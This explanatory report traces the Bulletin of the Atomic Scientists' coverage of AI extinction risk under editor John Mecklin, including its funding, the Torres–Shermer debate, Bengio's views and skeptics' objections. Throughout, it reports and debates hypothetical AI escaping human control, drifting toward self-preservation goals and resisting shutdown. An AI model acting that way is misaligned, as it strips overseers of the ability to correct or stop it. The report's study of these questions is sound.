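# The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on AI and Human Extinction under John Mecklin, 2014–2026

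## How AI entered the Bulletin's coverage

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is a nonprofit American magazine about human-made dangers. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, founded it in Chicago in 1945. Most people know it through the Doomsday Clock, a yearly judgment of how close humanity is to a self-made catastrophe, expressed as time left to midnight. The magazine began with nuclear weapons and later added climate change and various newer technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI).

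John Mecklin edited the Bulletin from January 2014 until summer 2026. During those years, researchers' disagreement about whether advanced AI could end humanity became very public. Some fear that people will build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human across nearly all tasks, and then fail to control it. On May 30, 2023, several hundred researchers and executives signed the 22-word extinction statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Other researchers think this fear is mistaken, or that it distracts from harm AI is already doing. The Bulletin printed both views, and had been writing about AI for some years before the statement.

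### The editor, the newsroom and the board

Before joining the Bulletin in 2011, Mecklin had been an investigative reporter at the Houston Post, the top editor of High Country News, which covers the American West, and editor in chief of the magazine Miller-McCune. He became the Bulletin's deputy editor and handled biological and chemical weapons and "emerging threats" in several fields, including the life sciences. In December 2013, the Bulletin announced in *John Mecklin to succeed Mindy Kay Bricker as Editor of the Bulletin* (2013) that he would become editor on January 1, 2014. The announcement ended with a standard paragraph on the threats the Bulletin covered, which listed nuclear weapons, climate change, chemical weapons and new technologies in the life sciences, but not AI.

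In early May 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) posted on Bluesky that Mecklin was stepping down after 12 years as editor in chief. His byline was still appearing on August 5. That month the Bulletin welcomed his successor, Sharon Weinberger, at the top of the announcements in *What's new at the Bulletin*. According to *Sharon Weinberger*, a biography from her publisher, Hachette, she had been national security editor of the Wall Street Journal since 2022 and had written books on nuclear weapons and on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

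An article in the Bulletin does not necessarily express the Bulletin's opinion, so this report distinguishes four sources. Outside contributors, mostly scientists and policy experts, write much of the magazine and speak for themselves. Staff writers and editors report and comment under their own names. Sara Goudarzi, the disruptive technologies editor, is the most important of them for AI. Mecklin chose and edited what ran, and sometimes wrote articles or gave interviews. The Science and Security Board, a panel of outside experts, sets the Clock.

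That board dates from 2008. Kennette Benedict, then the Bulletin's executive director, described its origin to Mecklin in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* (2025), a conversation he published for the magazine's 80th anniversary. She had split a single board into one that would handle money and communications and another that would set the Clock and advise on editorial content. When four new members joined in 2016, the Bulletin wrote in *The Bulletin welcomes new Board members* (2016) that the Science and Security Board also "serves as the Bulletin's Editorial Board." The board is therefore separate from the newsroom in its membership and its control of the Clock, but connected to it through this editorial role. Neither description mentions the board approving individual articles, so publication of a contributor's essay does not imply that the Clock's experts endorsed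 it.

Mecklin defended the variety. A week after the extinction statement, an interviewer for the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) suggested that Goudarzi's report on it had been skeptical, and asked what he and the newsroom thought. He answered that her piece had only noted the differing views, and that staff and contributors had always disagreed on the subjects the Bulletin covers. As an example he pointed to an article that the Bulletin's chief executive had just co-written for Newsweek, headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century." In its account of its mission, the magazine promises readers solutions and adds, "We are not a debating society," which fits a little awkwardly with how often it hosted debate on AI.

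### What "existential" means in the Bulletin

The word "existential" causes confusion in this debate because people use it for both human extinction and the collapse of civilization. Mecklin explained what he meant by it in a June 2026 Salon interview, *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that*. He said the Bulletin covers any technology that could threaten civilization, adding, "Maybe not enough to make humans go extinct." A few people might live through a full-scale nuclear war, but nothing like the present way of life would survive it.

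An existential threat in this wider sense could cause human extinction or end civilization while leaving some people alive. Extinction risk covers only the first of these outcomes. Mecklin seems to have used the wider sense for years. In 2022, in remarks that the Columbia Journalism Review later reprinted, he argued for covering existential problems first because otherwise "there won't be a civilization" in which the other problems could play out.

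If a faulty AI system reported a missile attack that wasn't happening and a government fired back, the result could be the end of civilization. That would be an existential threat by Mecklin's definition, though it doesn't require superintelligence, a machine with its own goals, or the death of every human. Someone can therefore think the extinction statement is nonsense and still want AI on the Bulletin's list. For the same reason, the Bulletin's descriptions of AI as existential are weak evidence that anyone there expected it to kill everybody. The extinction statement used the narrower word "extinction", as does the magazine's slogan, "We are opposed to extinction," though the work the slogan describes covers much more than that.

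### From biosecurity to "disruptive technologies"

The Bulletin was able to take up AI because Benedict had already broadened its scope for other reasons. When she arrived in 2005, the Bulletin was short of money and, in her view, lacked focus. She wanted it to return to the dangers of science and technology in general, which she believed had been the founders' concern. Eugene Rabinowitch, the first editor, had compared modern science to Pandora's box and expected it to release other dangers after the bomb. In January 2007 the Bulletin unveiled a redesigned Clock that took account of climate change and other technologies as well as nuclear weapons. Some board members objected that this would dilute the mission, and the Chicago Tribune agreed. Mecklin remembered the board still arguing about climate change when he joined four years later, though less than before.

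According to Mecklin, the magazine had three coverage areas in 2011: nuclear, climate and biosecurity. Biosecurity "eventually morphed into disruptive technologies," and he saw the new name as an opening to cover AI, asking what could be more disruptive than advances in it. He described the category to Salon as a "grab bag" of biological technologies, AI and some nanotechnology. By the end of 2025 he counted four areas, with biological threats again separate from "other disruptive technologies, including notably artificial intelligence."

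Around 2006, Mecklin lived near a small institute that worked on advanced AI, and he used to go to evening presentations by someone he knew there. A note to the anniversary conversation identifies it as the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Pensacola, Florida, then led by Kenneth Ford, a computer scientist who had worked at NASA. The talks convinced Mecklin that AI "was going to be a major deal." At the Bulletin he found an ally of sorts in Martin Rees, a British astronomer who was a member of its Board of Sponsors and was involved with a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk. Mecklin credited Rees with seeing early that AI might be an existential risk.

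Mecklin recalled that the magazine's AI coverage began with stories on the ethics of advancing AI. By his account, these made the Bulletin a natural outlet for writers worried about AI's existential risks, particularly a superintelligence "that would turn us all into pets or kill us all."

This recollection came almost twenty years after the talks in Pensacola, at a time when it was flattering to have been early on AI. Benedict backs him up. She told him in the same conversation that AI had been one of the first things he talked about when he came. The documents from the time are less clear, since the 2013 announcement of his promotion doesn't mention AI. Perhaps he talked about AI for a few years before the magazine included it in its description of itself. It had done so by the time Mecklin (2018) listed AI among the newer disruptive technologies, along with cyberweapons, synthetic biology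 and advanced robotics.

AI was still a minor subject for the Bulletin in 2020. That year Mecklin told E. Tammy Kim, who was profiling the magazine for the Columbia Journalism Review, that about 40 percent of its attention went to nuclear matters and 40 percent to climate. AI shared the remaining fifth, roughly, with other subjects, including biology, in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The review's summary of the profile describes disruptive technologies as a sort of "threat multiplier of the first two," meaning nuclear matters and climate.

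A threat multiplier makes another danger more likely or worse. Software that shortens the time a president has to judge a missile warning multiplies the nuclear threat, and a flood of convincing falsehoods can make it harder to agree on climate policy. On this view, AI matters because of its effect on nuclear and climate risks. The 2020 description had no obvious place for a superintelligence that escaped human control, which could end civilization without nuclear war or climate change.

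### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months AI was getting much more public attention. It is hard to measure exactly whether the Bulletin's AI coverage grew too, because the magazine's topic pages don't count articles by year, and its *artificial intelligence* page lists titles and authors without dates. Dated examples and the impressions of people who were there show that the Bulletin covered AI often, but they are not enough to calculate a rate of growth.

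In June 2023 an interviewer for the Columbia Journalism Review described the disruptive technologies section as centering largely on AI, with public health under a separate biosecurity heading. Three months later the magazine devoted an issue to AI. In a year-end review of her section's work, quoted in a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Goudarzi wrote that AI had taken up "a generous amount of real estate" in the Bulletin's digital pages. She added that authors and editors had been trying to get past the noise and explain how the systems worked. Her account of the coverage is an insider's judgment rather than a measurement, though she edited the articles herself.

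The September 2023 issue was titled "The hype, peril, and promise of artificial intelligence." In its September 11 newsletter, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) presented the issue as covering the advantages and risks of expanding AI, a much broader subject than extinction. The same newsletter linked to an article arguing that anyone worried about humanity should be more scared of humans than of AI. Readers who had come from the extinction statement that spring would have found the magazine assessing claims about AI, including the frightening ones, rather than simply passing on an alarm.

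Its introduction was written by ChatGPT-3.5, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, "on behalf of" Mecklin, as the newsletter told subscribers. A library record for the piece, Mecklin (2023), *Introduction*, nonetheless lists him as main author, so anyone who finds it in a catalog could easily take it for his own writing. Mecklin was responsible for commissioning and printing it, and the choice showed readers what the technology could do with a routine editorial task. An editor would normally use an introduction to set out his own view of the subject, but this one should not be used as evidence of Mecklin's opinions, which appear in his interviews and signed articles.

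The Bulletin's AI articles continued to cover a wide range of subjects afterwards. One page of the undated topic list evidently comes from the months around the US presidential election of November 2024. It includes memos to Donald Trump on AI in nuclear command and control and on open-source development, a piece on surveillance at the border, interviews about elections, and an essay by Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero on what the comparison between AI and the atom bomb gets right and wrong. Another memo, by Walter Scheirer, urged policies aimed at "real—not speculative—concerns." The dozen titles on that page present AI mainly as a matter of politics, weapons and government, and none mentions extinction or superintelligence. However, titles are weak evidence of what articles argue, and another page might look different.

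A second topic page, *large language models*, gathers articles about systems like ChatGPT and has a similar mix. Thomas Gaulkin reported there on what happened when experts on weapons of mass destruction tried to make OpenAI's GPT-4 do bad things. Matthew Walsh argued that AI for designing biological molecules needs different regulation from chatbots, and Ian Reynolds examined the reliability of military AI in the 2026 war in Iran. Much of this would have fitted the old idea of a threat multiplier.

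*AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026), published in July 2026, was one of Mecklin's last articles as editor. It reported on an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican, who warned that an "AI-nuke nexus" was eroding human control over existential decisions. By August, the Bulletin was seeking editorial fellows in just two subjects, biosecurity and "disruptive technology/AI," as Mecklin (2026) announced in *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow*. AI had once been a minor part of the Bulletin's disruptive technology category, but the new label treated it as nearly the whole category.

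### The AI Power Trip and its funding

The Bulletin made its largest single commitment to AI coverage in the last year of Mecklin's editorship. On October 6, 2025, it launched *The AI Power Trip* (2025) in a newsletter, a year-long project on how the people and organizations developing AI "are gaining control" of government, information, energy and the military-industrial complex. In December, Mecklin told Benedict that the project included major investigative reporting and had received significant funding from the Future of Life Institute.

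The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and it is not neutral on the question of extinction. It has promoted a call to prohibit superintelligence, with the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories. Its record of the grant, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), is dated July 8, 2025 and lists a recommended amount of $315,975. The money was for articles investigating how AI developers gain power in politics, information control and military systems.

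The Bulletin disclosed this support from the start. It named the institute as the backer in the newsletter that introduced the series, and Mecklin brought up the money unprompted in an anniversary issue that was temporarily free to all readers.

The series' stated subject is the power of companies. Neither the newsletter nor the grant summary mentions extinction, superintelligence or misalignment (a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want). The launch newsletter carried a report by Jeremy Hsu on the damage that a new fee for H-1B visas, which let American firms hire skilled foreigners, could do to AI research. It also included a video of the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian discussing the use of AI to predict people's behavior. In December 2025 the magazine ran another article by Hsu, *When It All Comes Crashing Down* (2025), on the danger that AI investment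 had become a bubble and on what its collapse would cost. The article fits the series' theme, whether or not the grant paid for it. It would be an odd choice for a campaign about all-powerful machines, since Hsu warned that marketing hype was running ahead of AI's current value.

Goudarzi's review of the year took up the same theme. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) introduced her selection of articles in its newsletter of January 1, 2026, under a headline about how Big Tech had "redefined governance and the economy." People who think the extinction fear is a distraction often say that the press should be looking at the power AI companies hold now. By the institute's own description of the grant, its money was going to a subject that its critics also care about.

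It is unclear whether the funding shaped the coverage anyway. The Bulletin lists an editorial independence policy on its website. When the institute supported a different newsroom in July 2026, it stated in *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026) that it "does not exercise editorial control" over the reporting. The entry for the Bulletin's grant, which is a year older and only one sentence long, has no such statement. This omission should not be read as a sign of control, since the institute may have started writing fuller entries.

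It was not the only funder. According to *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), the Carnegie Corporation began 36 months of general support in September 2025, not tied to any series. Benedict recalled earlier funding from the MacArthur Foundation and NATO.

Mecklin included AI in his list of disruptive technologies in 2018, and the magazine devoted an issue to it in September 2023. That was almost two years before the institute published its grant, so the grant cannot be the reason the Bulletin took up AI. A grant record does not show whether the money affected particular articles after October 2025. Showing that would take something like a dropped story, a conclusion changed at the funder's request, or testimony from an editor.

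## The case that AI could end humanity, as the Bulletin printed it

In 2017 Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of Skeptic magazine, argued in the magazine that AI is not an existential threat. The Pocketmags text of his article, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*, begins with a list of earlier existential warnings, including nuclear war, overpopulation, asteroid strikes and Vladimir Putin. He thought fear of runaway AI was another version of an old myth about humans playing God with their technology.

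That October, the Bulletin printed a reply by Émile P. Torres, an outside contributor. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) set out the argument for extinction risk and corrected what Torres saw as Shermer's mistakes. Torres mentioned having written for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the Bulletin's series on AI and power eight years later. Shermer published a longer version of his case in *Skeptic* in July 2024, so both his old and new objections can be compared with each of Torres's premises.

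### Intelligence as power

Torres's first premise was that the smarter an organism is, the more power it has to reshape its surroundings to suit its goals, whatever those are. Ants dig underground colonies, but people have bulldozers and destroy those colonies when they build suburbs, even though they don't hate ants. Torres worried that a superintelligence might treat humanity the same way.

Torres thought a computer program could act through any electronic device within reach, including laboratory equipment, satellites and nuclear warning systems. Torres also calculated that a simulated human brain could earn a PhD in less than five minutes, compared with more than eight years for a person. That implies a speed-up of about a million times, the figure that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had used in a passage Shermer quoted. However, the calculation covers only thinking. Much of a chemist's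 PhD is spent waiting for experiments, which a faster mind would not shorten.

In a 2024 article, Shermer answers the power premise with an argument from the robotics engineer Alan Winfield. For disaster to follow, people must build a human-level AI, the AI must come to understand its own workings, use that understanding to become superintelligent, and start consuming resources, and people must then fail to shut it down. Winfield called this improbable. Requiring so many conditions does lower the odds, but by less than it seems if meeting some makes others more likely. A superintelligent system, for example, would probably be quite hard to shut down.

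Shermer also borrowed an argument from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubted that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. Torres's scenario doesn't require anyone to do that. People connect software to banks, power grids and laboratories one system at a time, usually for good reasons.

### Harm without malice

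In 2017, Shermer complained that AI doomsayers project human nature onto machines. He argued that an "evil" superintelligence would need traits like vengeance and competitiveness, which no programmer would bother to include. He quoted Pinker, who said doomsday stories about AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence."

Torres replied that no serious AI expert was worried about evil machines. Writers on AI safety constantly warned against anthropomorphizing, and many were worried because an AI's mind might be so unlike a human one that people couldn't predict it. Pinker himself helped Torres's case when he wrote that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself," meaning that being smart is different from wanting something. If that is right, a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, good or bad.

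Shermer's second argument came from the science writer Michael Chorost, who held that an AI without feelings could not want anything, let alone resist humans. Torres called this the worst error in the article, since a bulldozer will wreck a city if someone wedges the throttle forward with a shoe, and a heat-seeking missile needs no emotions to strike its target. The missile is the better example because the extinction argument requires a system that adjusts its course when something gets in the way, which a bulldozer with a wedged throttle cannot do.

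Torres has the stronger argument in this exchange, and by 2024 Shermer had put more weight on a different one. According to Chorost, an AI that wanted things would develop a moral sense, because humans would reward and punish it and it would have to bargain in a human economy. By the time it could imagine covering the Earth with solar panels, it would know that doing so was wrong. This argument might work for an AI about as capable as a person, but it is much less convincing for a superintelligence, because people can teach a system through punishment only while they are strong enough to punish it.

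### A near miss in human values

Even well-meaning programmers might give a superintelligence the wrong goals. Torres imagined telling a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible. The passenger might arrive covered in vomit, and in legal trouble if the car had run someone over. The instruction left out many things that people take for granted, such as not driving through farm fields. Forgetting one of them in a car's instructions would perhaps kill a few people, but with a superintelligence the harm could be global.

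Philosophers have failed for more than 2,500 years to agree on what human values are. Torres went further and argued that getting them 90 percent right might not be enough, just as dialing nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90 percent similar. This is the weakest step in the article. Phone numbers are all-or-nothing because engineers designed them to be. In Torres's car example, the outcomes worsen by degrees, and a carsick passenger is much better off than a dead one. Some small errors in an AI's values may be fatal and others merely annoying, but an analogy can't show which kind is more common.

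Pinker, whom Shermer quotes, objects that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains would hardly cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding." Chatbots have strengthened this objection in one respect, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing and any of them could explain why the car shouldn't run anyone over. Torres's description of loading values into a machine one at a time now looks dated. Even so, a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else, so the objection addresses the problem of misunderstanding but not the problem of motive.

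### Time to see it coming

Shermer expected "time enough to see it coming" because most technologies, including AI, improve incrementally. Torres answered that AIs, unlike cars, can build better versions of themselves. A program whose main goal was to design more intelligent programs might improve itself repeatedly, using each improvement to make the next. AI researchers call this process recursive self-improvement and its possible result an intelligence explosion.

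Torres wrote of the odds, "No one really knows." Feedback of this kind can produce exponential growth, but it can also slow if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Torres cited surveys in which AI experts thought human-level AI was almost certain by the end of the century.

In the 2024 version, Shermer wrote that any dangerous turn would come with road signs, leaving people time to "grab the wheel" and reprogram the system. This assumes they would recognize the signs, agree on what they meant and know how to reprogram the system. In a Scientific American column, Shermer added that apocalyptic predictions have a historical success rate of zero. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the rate for those predictions could only be zero. The record is a fair reason to distrust prophets in general, but it is very weak evidence about any particular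 danger.

Torres ended by conceding that superintelligence "could very well turn out to be an over-hyped risk," but added that it also might not. Earlier in the article, Torres had agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the "default outcome" of superintelligence would be doom. (Edward Moore Geist had reviewed Bostrom's book on the subject skeptically for the Bulletin in 2015.) The two statements are compatible because Torres thought a superintelligence would probably be fatal if people built one without first learning to control it, but was unsure whether they ever would build one. If they did solve the control problem, Torres expected a future "brighter than ever before." Torres asked for caution and mainly accused Shermer of overconfidence. Shermer seems to have become a little less confident. According to his 2017 title, AI is not an existential threat, and according to the matching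 heading in 2024, it is "very likely" not one.

Torres wrote for the Bulletin again in April 2019, warning in *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence* (Torres, 2019) that the default outcome of failing to solve the control problem before the first AGI could be "total human annihilation." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Torres also made a new, political argument that countries in an arms race would almost certainly cut safety precautions to build AGI first, which could kill everyone, including the winner. Shermer's point about incremental progress offers little comfort here, because governments that see the danger coming may still think they can't risk slowing down. Torres may no longer hold the views in the 2017 and 2019 articles.

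### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, the Bulletin published *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio*, an interview by the journalist Susan D'Agostino that Wired republished. Bengio had himself done a good deal of the research that Torres wrote about. He founded Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI.

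Bengio had explained his change of mind in a post on his own website, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. For most of his career, he wrote, the work was academic and beautiful to him, and AI was so far from human abilities that he gave no thought to how people might misuse it. He came to think he had been "wrong and short-sighted" about this, and that he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman systems. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but he now thought, with 90 percent confidence, that it would take 5 to 20 years.

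According to Best of AI's *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023), a summary of the interview, Bengio gave D'Agostino a looser range of a few years to a few decades. He worried that the shorter timescale might leave too little time to prepare. He also discussed dangers that don't depend on a machine having its own goals, such as people using AI for cyberattacks or to design lethal substances, and the possibility of AI controlling the launch of nuclear weapons.

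D'Agostino and Bengio also discussed taboos among AI researchers and why the best of them disagree over the risks. In his post, Bengio had called the disagreement puzzling because these were rational colleagues who shared humanist values. His explanation was partly psychological. People who have built a career and an identity on their work find it hard to accept that it may be dangerous. This is believable, and rather brave since he was describing himself. But it can't show who is right, because researchers who have publicly warned of catastrophe also have reputations to protect. Bengio seems to have recognized this, as he asked everyone to be humbler and to accept that society must make important decisions without a consensus.

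Bengio wanted regulation and international treaties like those for nuclear weapons. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization* quotes him from the interview as saying that regulation can make catastrophes less likely, delay them or limit their size. He didn't say it could rule them out, which is presumably why he also wanted a "humanity defense organization" to protect people against events that could otherwise destroy them. He also worried that even if people could control AI safely, a few companies might use it to dominate the economy and then politics, which could endanger democracy.

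This case is broader than Torres's, and most of it would still hold if superintelligence were impossible. Bengio (2023) had presented it in much the same way that July, when he told a US Senate committee about risks ranging from threats to democracy to a possible loss of control over humankind's future.

His alarm has risen and fallen since. In October 2025 he warned that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could bring about human extinction within ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). Three months later he told Fortune (2026) that his latest research pointed to a technical solution for the biggest risks, and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin." Citing the 2023 interview alone as his settled opinion would leave out both statements.

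### AI and the bomb

In May 2023, the Bulletin's chief executive co-wrote a Newsweek article that directly compared AI with nuclear weapons. Mecklin pointed to the article in his interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, after the interviewer asked how AI developers who warn of its dangers differ from the Bulletin's founders. The chief executive is not part of the newsroom or the Science and Security Board, so the article's headline is not an official position of either.

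The comparison holds in some ways. Shermer's 2017 article quotes a version of it from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that nuclear physicists first wanted an inexhaustible supply of energy, though the possibility of weapons was obvious from the beginning. He suggested that unlimited intelligence might also seem wonderful until one thinks about the risks. Other parallels are Torres's arms race and scientists' warnings to the public about their own invention.

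The nuclear analogy fits misuse and accidents better than it fits loss of control, which matters most for extinction. A warhead has no goals. It explodes because someone gives an order or makes a mistake, and physicists can calculate what it will do. Torres feared a system that would choose its own means and might get around attempts to stop it, and nobody can calculate how that would go. The analogy also suggests the wider meaning of "existential," since Mecklin thought a few people might survive a full-scale nuclear war.

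*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI), warns that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack could encourage policy based on the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. Its title proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison than nuclear war. AI can also contribute to an actual nuclear war, as Slovic and Lin (2026) argued in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin after Mecklin had left.

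### From misalignment to extinction

Torres argued for the misalignment premise with thought experiments, such as one about a self-driving car. Even a real case of misalignment would not establish extinction risk, because a system can pursue something its makers didn't want and still be far too weak to kill everyone.

The argument that misalignment would lead to extinction needs further premises about what AI could do and whether people could stop it. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a May 2025 opinion article in Scientific American, Vermeer argued that causing human extinction would not be easy even for AI. That December, Kraus (2025) reviewed a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. As the review's title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, indicates, he did not think they had proved their case.

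Russell is more worried. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* he described AI as having crossed a threshold beyond which a system can achieve its objectives even if they aren't what people want. He added that such transitions are not sharp. The possible results range from cyberattacks on infrastructure to extinction, so someone could accept everything Russell says about control and still think humanity will survive.

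Some people who work on the problem do consider extinction alarmingly likely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His statement about the missing plan is more useful as evidence than his estimate, because he is in a position to know what plans Anthropic has. It also bears on Shermer's advice to grab the wheel, which assumes that a way to steer AI exists. The estimate is a personal judgment, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that there is no scientific way to determine such odds. Estimates are also hard to compare, because some people who give a probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while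 others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

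## The case that the extinction fear is mistaken or a distraction

People who reject the extinction fear often treat three separate claims as one: that superintelligence is unlikely, that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, and that humans are more dangerous than machines. The Bulletin published all three. Each can be true without the others, so evidence against one is often no evidence against the other two. Someone who expects superintelligence within ten years may still think that talking about it helps companies avoid questions about what they do today. It is also possible to think superintelligence impossible and see no serious harm from AI at present.

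### Geist's technical objections

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Elon Musk recommended it and gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Geist (2015), a historian with a nuclear security fellowship at Stanford, reviewed the book for the Bulletin in *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* and wrote that Bostrom was proposing "a solution that will not work to a problem that probably does not exist." The full review is also available from TRANSCEND Media Service (2015).

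Bostrom thought a machine of roughly human ability might improve itself to godlike power within days or even minutes. Geist answered with the history of earlier attempts. In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that compared its current state with a goal and chose steps to reduce the difference. They hoped that a few powerful methods of inference would be enough for superhuman intelligence, and even tried to make the program improve itself. It could solve any fully specified problem, but most real problems are hard because no one has fully specified them. In the 1970s, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford concluded that almost any inference method would do, because a program's power came from its knowledge. If he was right, a machine could not become superintelligent just by improving its own reasoning. It would have to learn about the world,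 and Geist thought that even a smarter-than-human AI would need the usual experiments and failures to learn.

By the end of the 1980s, mathematical analyses had shown that even simple-looking languages for representing knowledge were intractable, meaning that in the worst case the time needed to answer a query grew exponentially as facts were added. If every additional fact doubled the time, thirty more facts would multiply it by about a billion. Geist concluded that extra data and computing power would always bring diminishing returns.

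This is a good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion could happen over a weekend, but a weaker reason to doubt superintelligence, since worst cases may be rare in practice and human brains face the same mathematical limits. Geist accepted that these hurdles wouldn't prevent human-level AI. His argument therefore implies a limit somewhere above human ability, but we can't tell from it how far above.

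He also used the example of EURISKO, a program that could rewrite its own concepts and rules. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, entered it in a national wargame tournament in 1981. Experienced players laughed at its fleet of imaginary warships and then lost to it. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and it won again. Lenat nonetheless claimed 60 percent of the credit, because most of EURISKO's original ideas were stupid and he had to help weed them out. He eventually had to limit its ability to modify itself, because some of the changes damaged how it worked.

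For Geist, this meant that the goals of a machine that keeps inventing new concepts may not keep the same meaning. He expected those goals to mutate, probably toward something like survival and reproduction. That is a serious objection to Bostrom's plan of giving a machine friendly values and trusting it to keep them. But it also makes the extinction problem look worse, because a capable machine whose goals have drifted toward its own survival is close to what Torres feared.

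Geist still agreed with Bostrom and Musk that it was time to take AI's ethical and policy questions seriously. He was worried about unemployment, surveillance and weapons, including a Pentagon project for submarine-hunting drones that might upset long-standing strategic assumptions. He wrote that AI could threaten human survival without being smarter than humans if it made the technologies behind older existential threats "faster, cheaper, and more deadly." But he called superintelligence "mostly a distraction" and thought the money for Bostrom's research program would do more good if it went to existing existential risks. His charge of distraction depends entirely on his technical argument.

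### Present harms and the charge of distraction

Goudarzi's (2023) argument depends less on what future machines can do. On May 30, 2023, the day the extinction statement appeared, she reported that its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. She contrasted obvious effects of AI, such as misinformation, bias and plagiarism, with "more hypothetical, science fictionish possibilities." She pointed out that AI was not a tsunami and that people who feared their own technology could stop releasing it.

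She then quoted a tweet by Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who said "AI bros" were screaming about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, wasteful energy use, the spread of bias and the pollution of information. Bender said to "make like Scooby-Doo and remove their mask." She has since gone further, arguing on a KQED podcast with the researcher Alex Hanna that AI boosters and doomers are two sides of the same coin.

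Bender's suspicion is reasonable about some executives, who gain if the public thinks their product is almost unimaginably powerful. But it explains the professors on the list less well, and a person can give a true warning for selfish reasons. Goudarzi asked why nobody hits the brakes, but as she reported, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had called in March for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

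Goudarzi (2023) returned to the subject that September in *Popping the chatbot hype balloon*, an article in the Bulletin's AI issue. She separated tangible concerns, such as discrimination at scale and the harvesting of personal data, from the fear that chatbots would lead to machines with human-like minds. She argued that people could judge these concerns better if they understood how chatbots work and how much human labor and data go into them. She called chatbots innovative but "hardly the stuff of science fiction." The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) newsletter presented the article as her evaluation of the fear that machines would surpass human intelligence.

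Goudarzi's step from mechanism to judgment is easier to follow alongside her May article, where she had written that language models predict text by analyzing patterns, without real understanding or knowledge, and so often produce errors in an authoritative tone. This is a good reason not to believe that a chatbot already has a mind because it talks like one. It is a weaker answer to the extinction fear, which is about later and more capable systems. Knowing that a system learned by predicting text is not enough to judge how good it can become at planning or science. The danger also does not require a human-like mind. Geist, who was skeptical of the fear, thought Bostrom was right to set consciousness aside, and added that machines able to carry out elaborate plans without self-awareness might be the more dangerous kind.

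There is little evidence on whether the warnings distract anybody. In the same September issue, Cerf and Waytz, in *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans*, cited research suggesting that people have a "finite pool of attention," so that more attention to one threat means less for others. That makes distraction plausible, but showing that it happened would require evidence that coverage or regulation of, say, biased hiring software fell because of the extinction statement. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, studied company websites, technology leaders' writing and interviews, and New York Times articles, and traced the hype around chatbots to privileged insiders and a media frenzy that fed each other. This explains how chatbots got so much attention, some of which presumably went to their harms.

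The usual reply is that work on present harms need not compete with work on extinction risk. After a Los Angeles Times essay argued that "the real danger is us," a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that calling one danger "the real" one creates a "false conflict" between goals that may support each other. A seemingly anonymous forum comment carries little authority, but actual policies support the point. Outside testing, a duty to report accidents and protection for employees who speak up would help both people who worry about discrimination and those who worry about losing control of AI.

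Both groups also discuss corporate power, the theme of Goudarzi's review of 2025. The Bulletin newsletter that introduced her review carried an article on catastrophic AI risk by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. He observed that some of the most powerful companies on Earth were driving AI's development, and he called for independent voices on its risks. A company with enough influence to weaken privacy rules could probably weaken rules on superintelligence too.

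But the two causes do sometimes compete. A grant spent on one research program can't be spent on another, which was Geist's complaint, and legislators have limited time. A company might also propose rules about distant dangers in the hope of avoiding rules about its current products. In such cases, people have to decide how likely and how bad each harm is.

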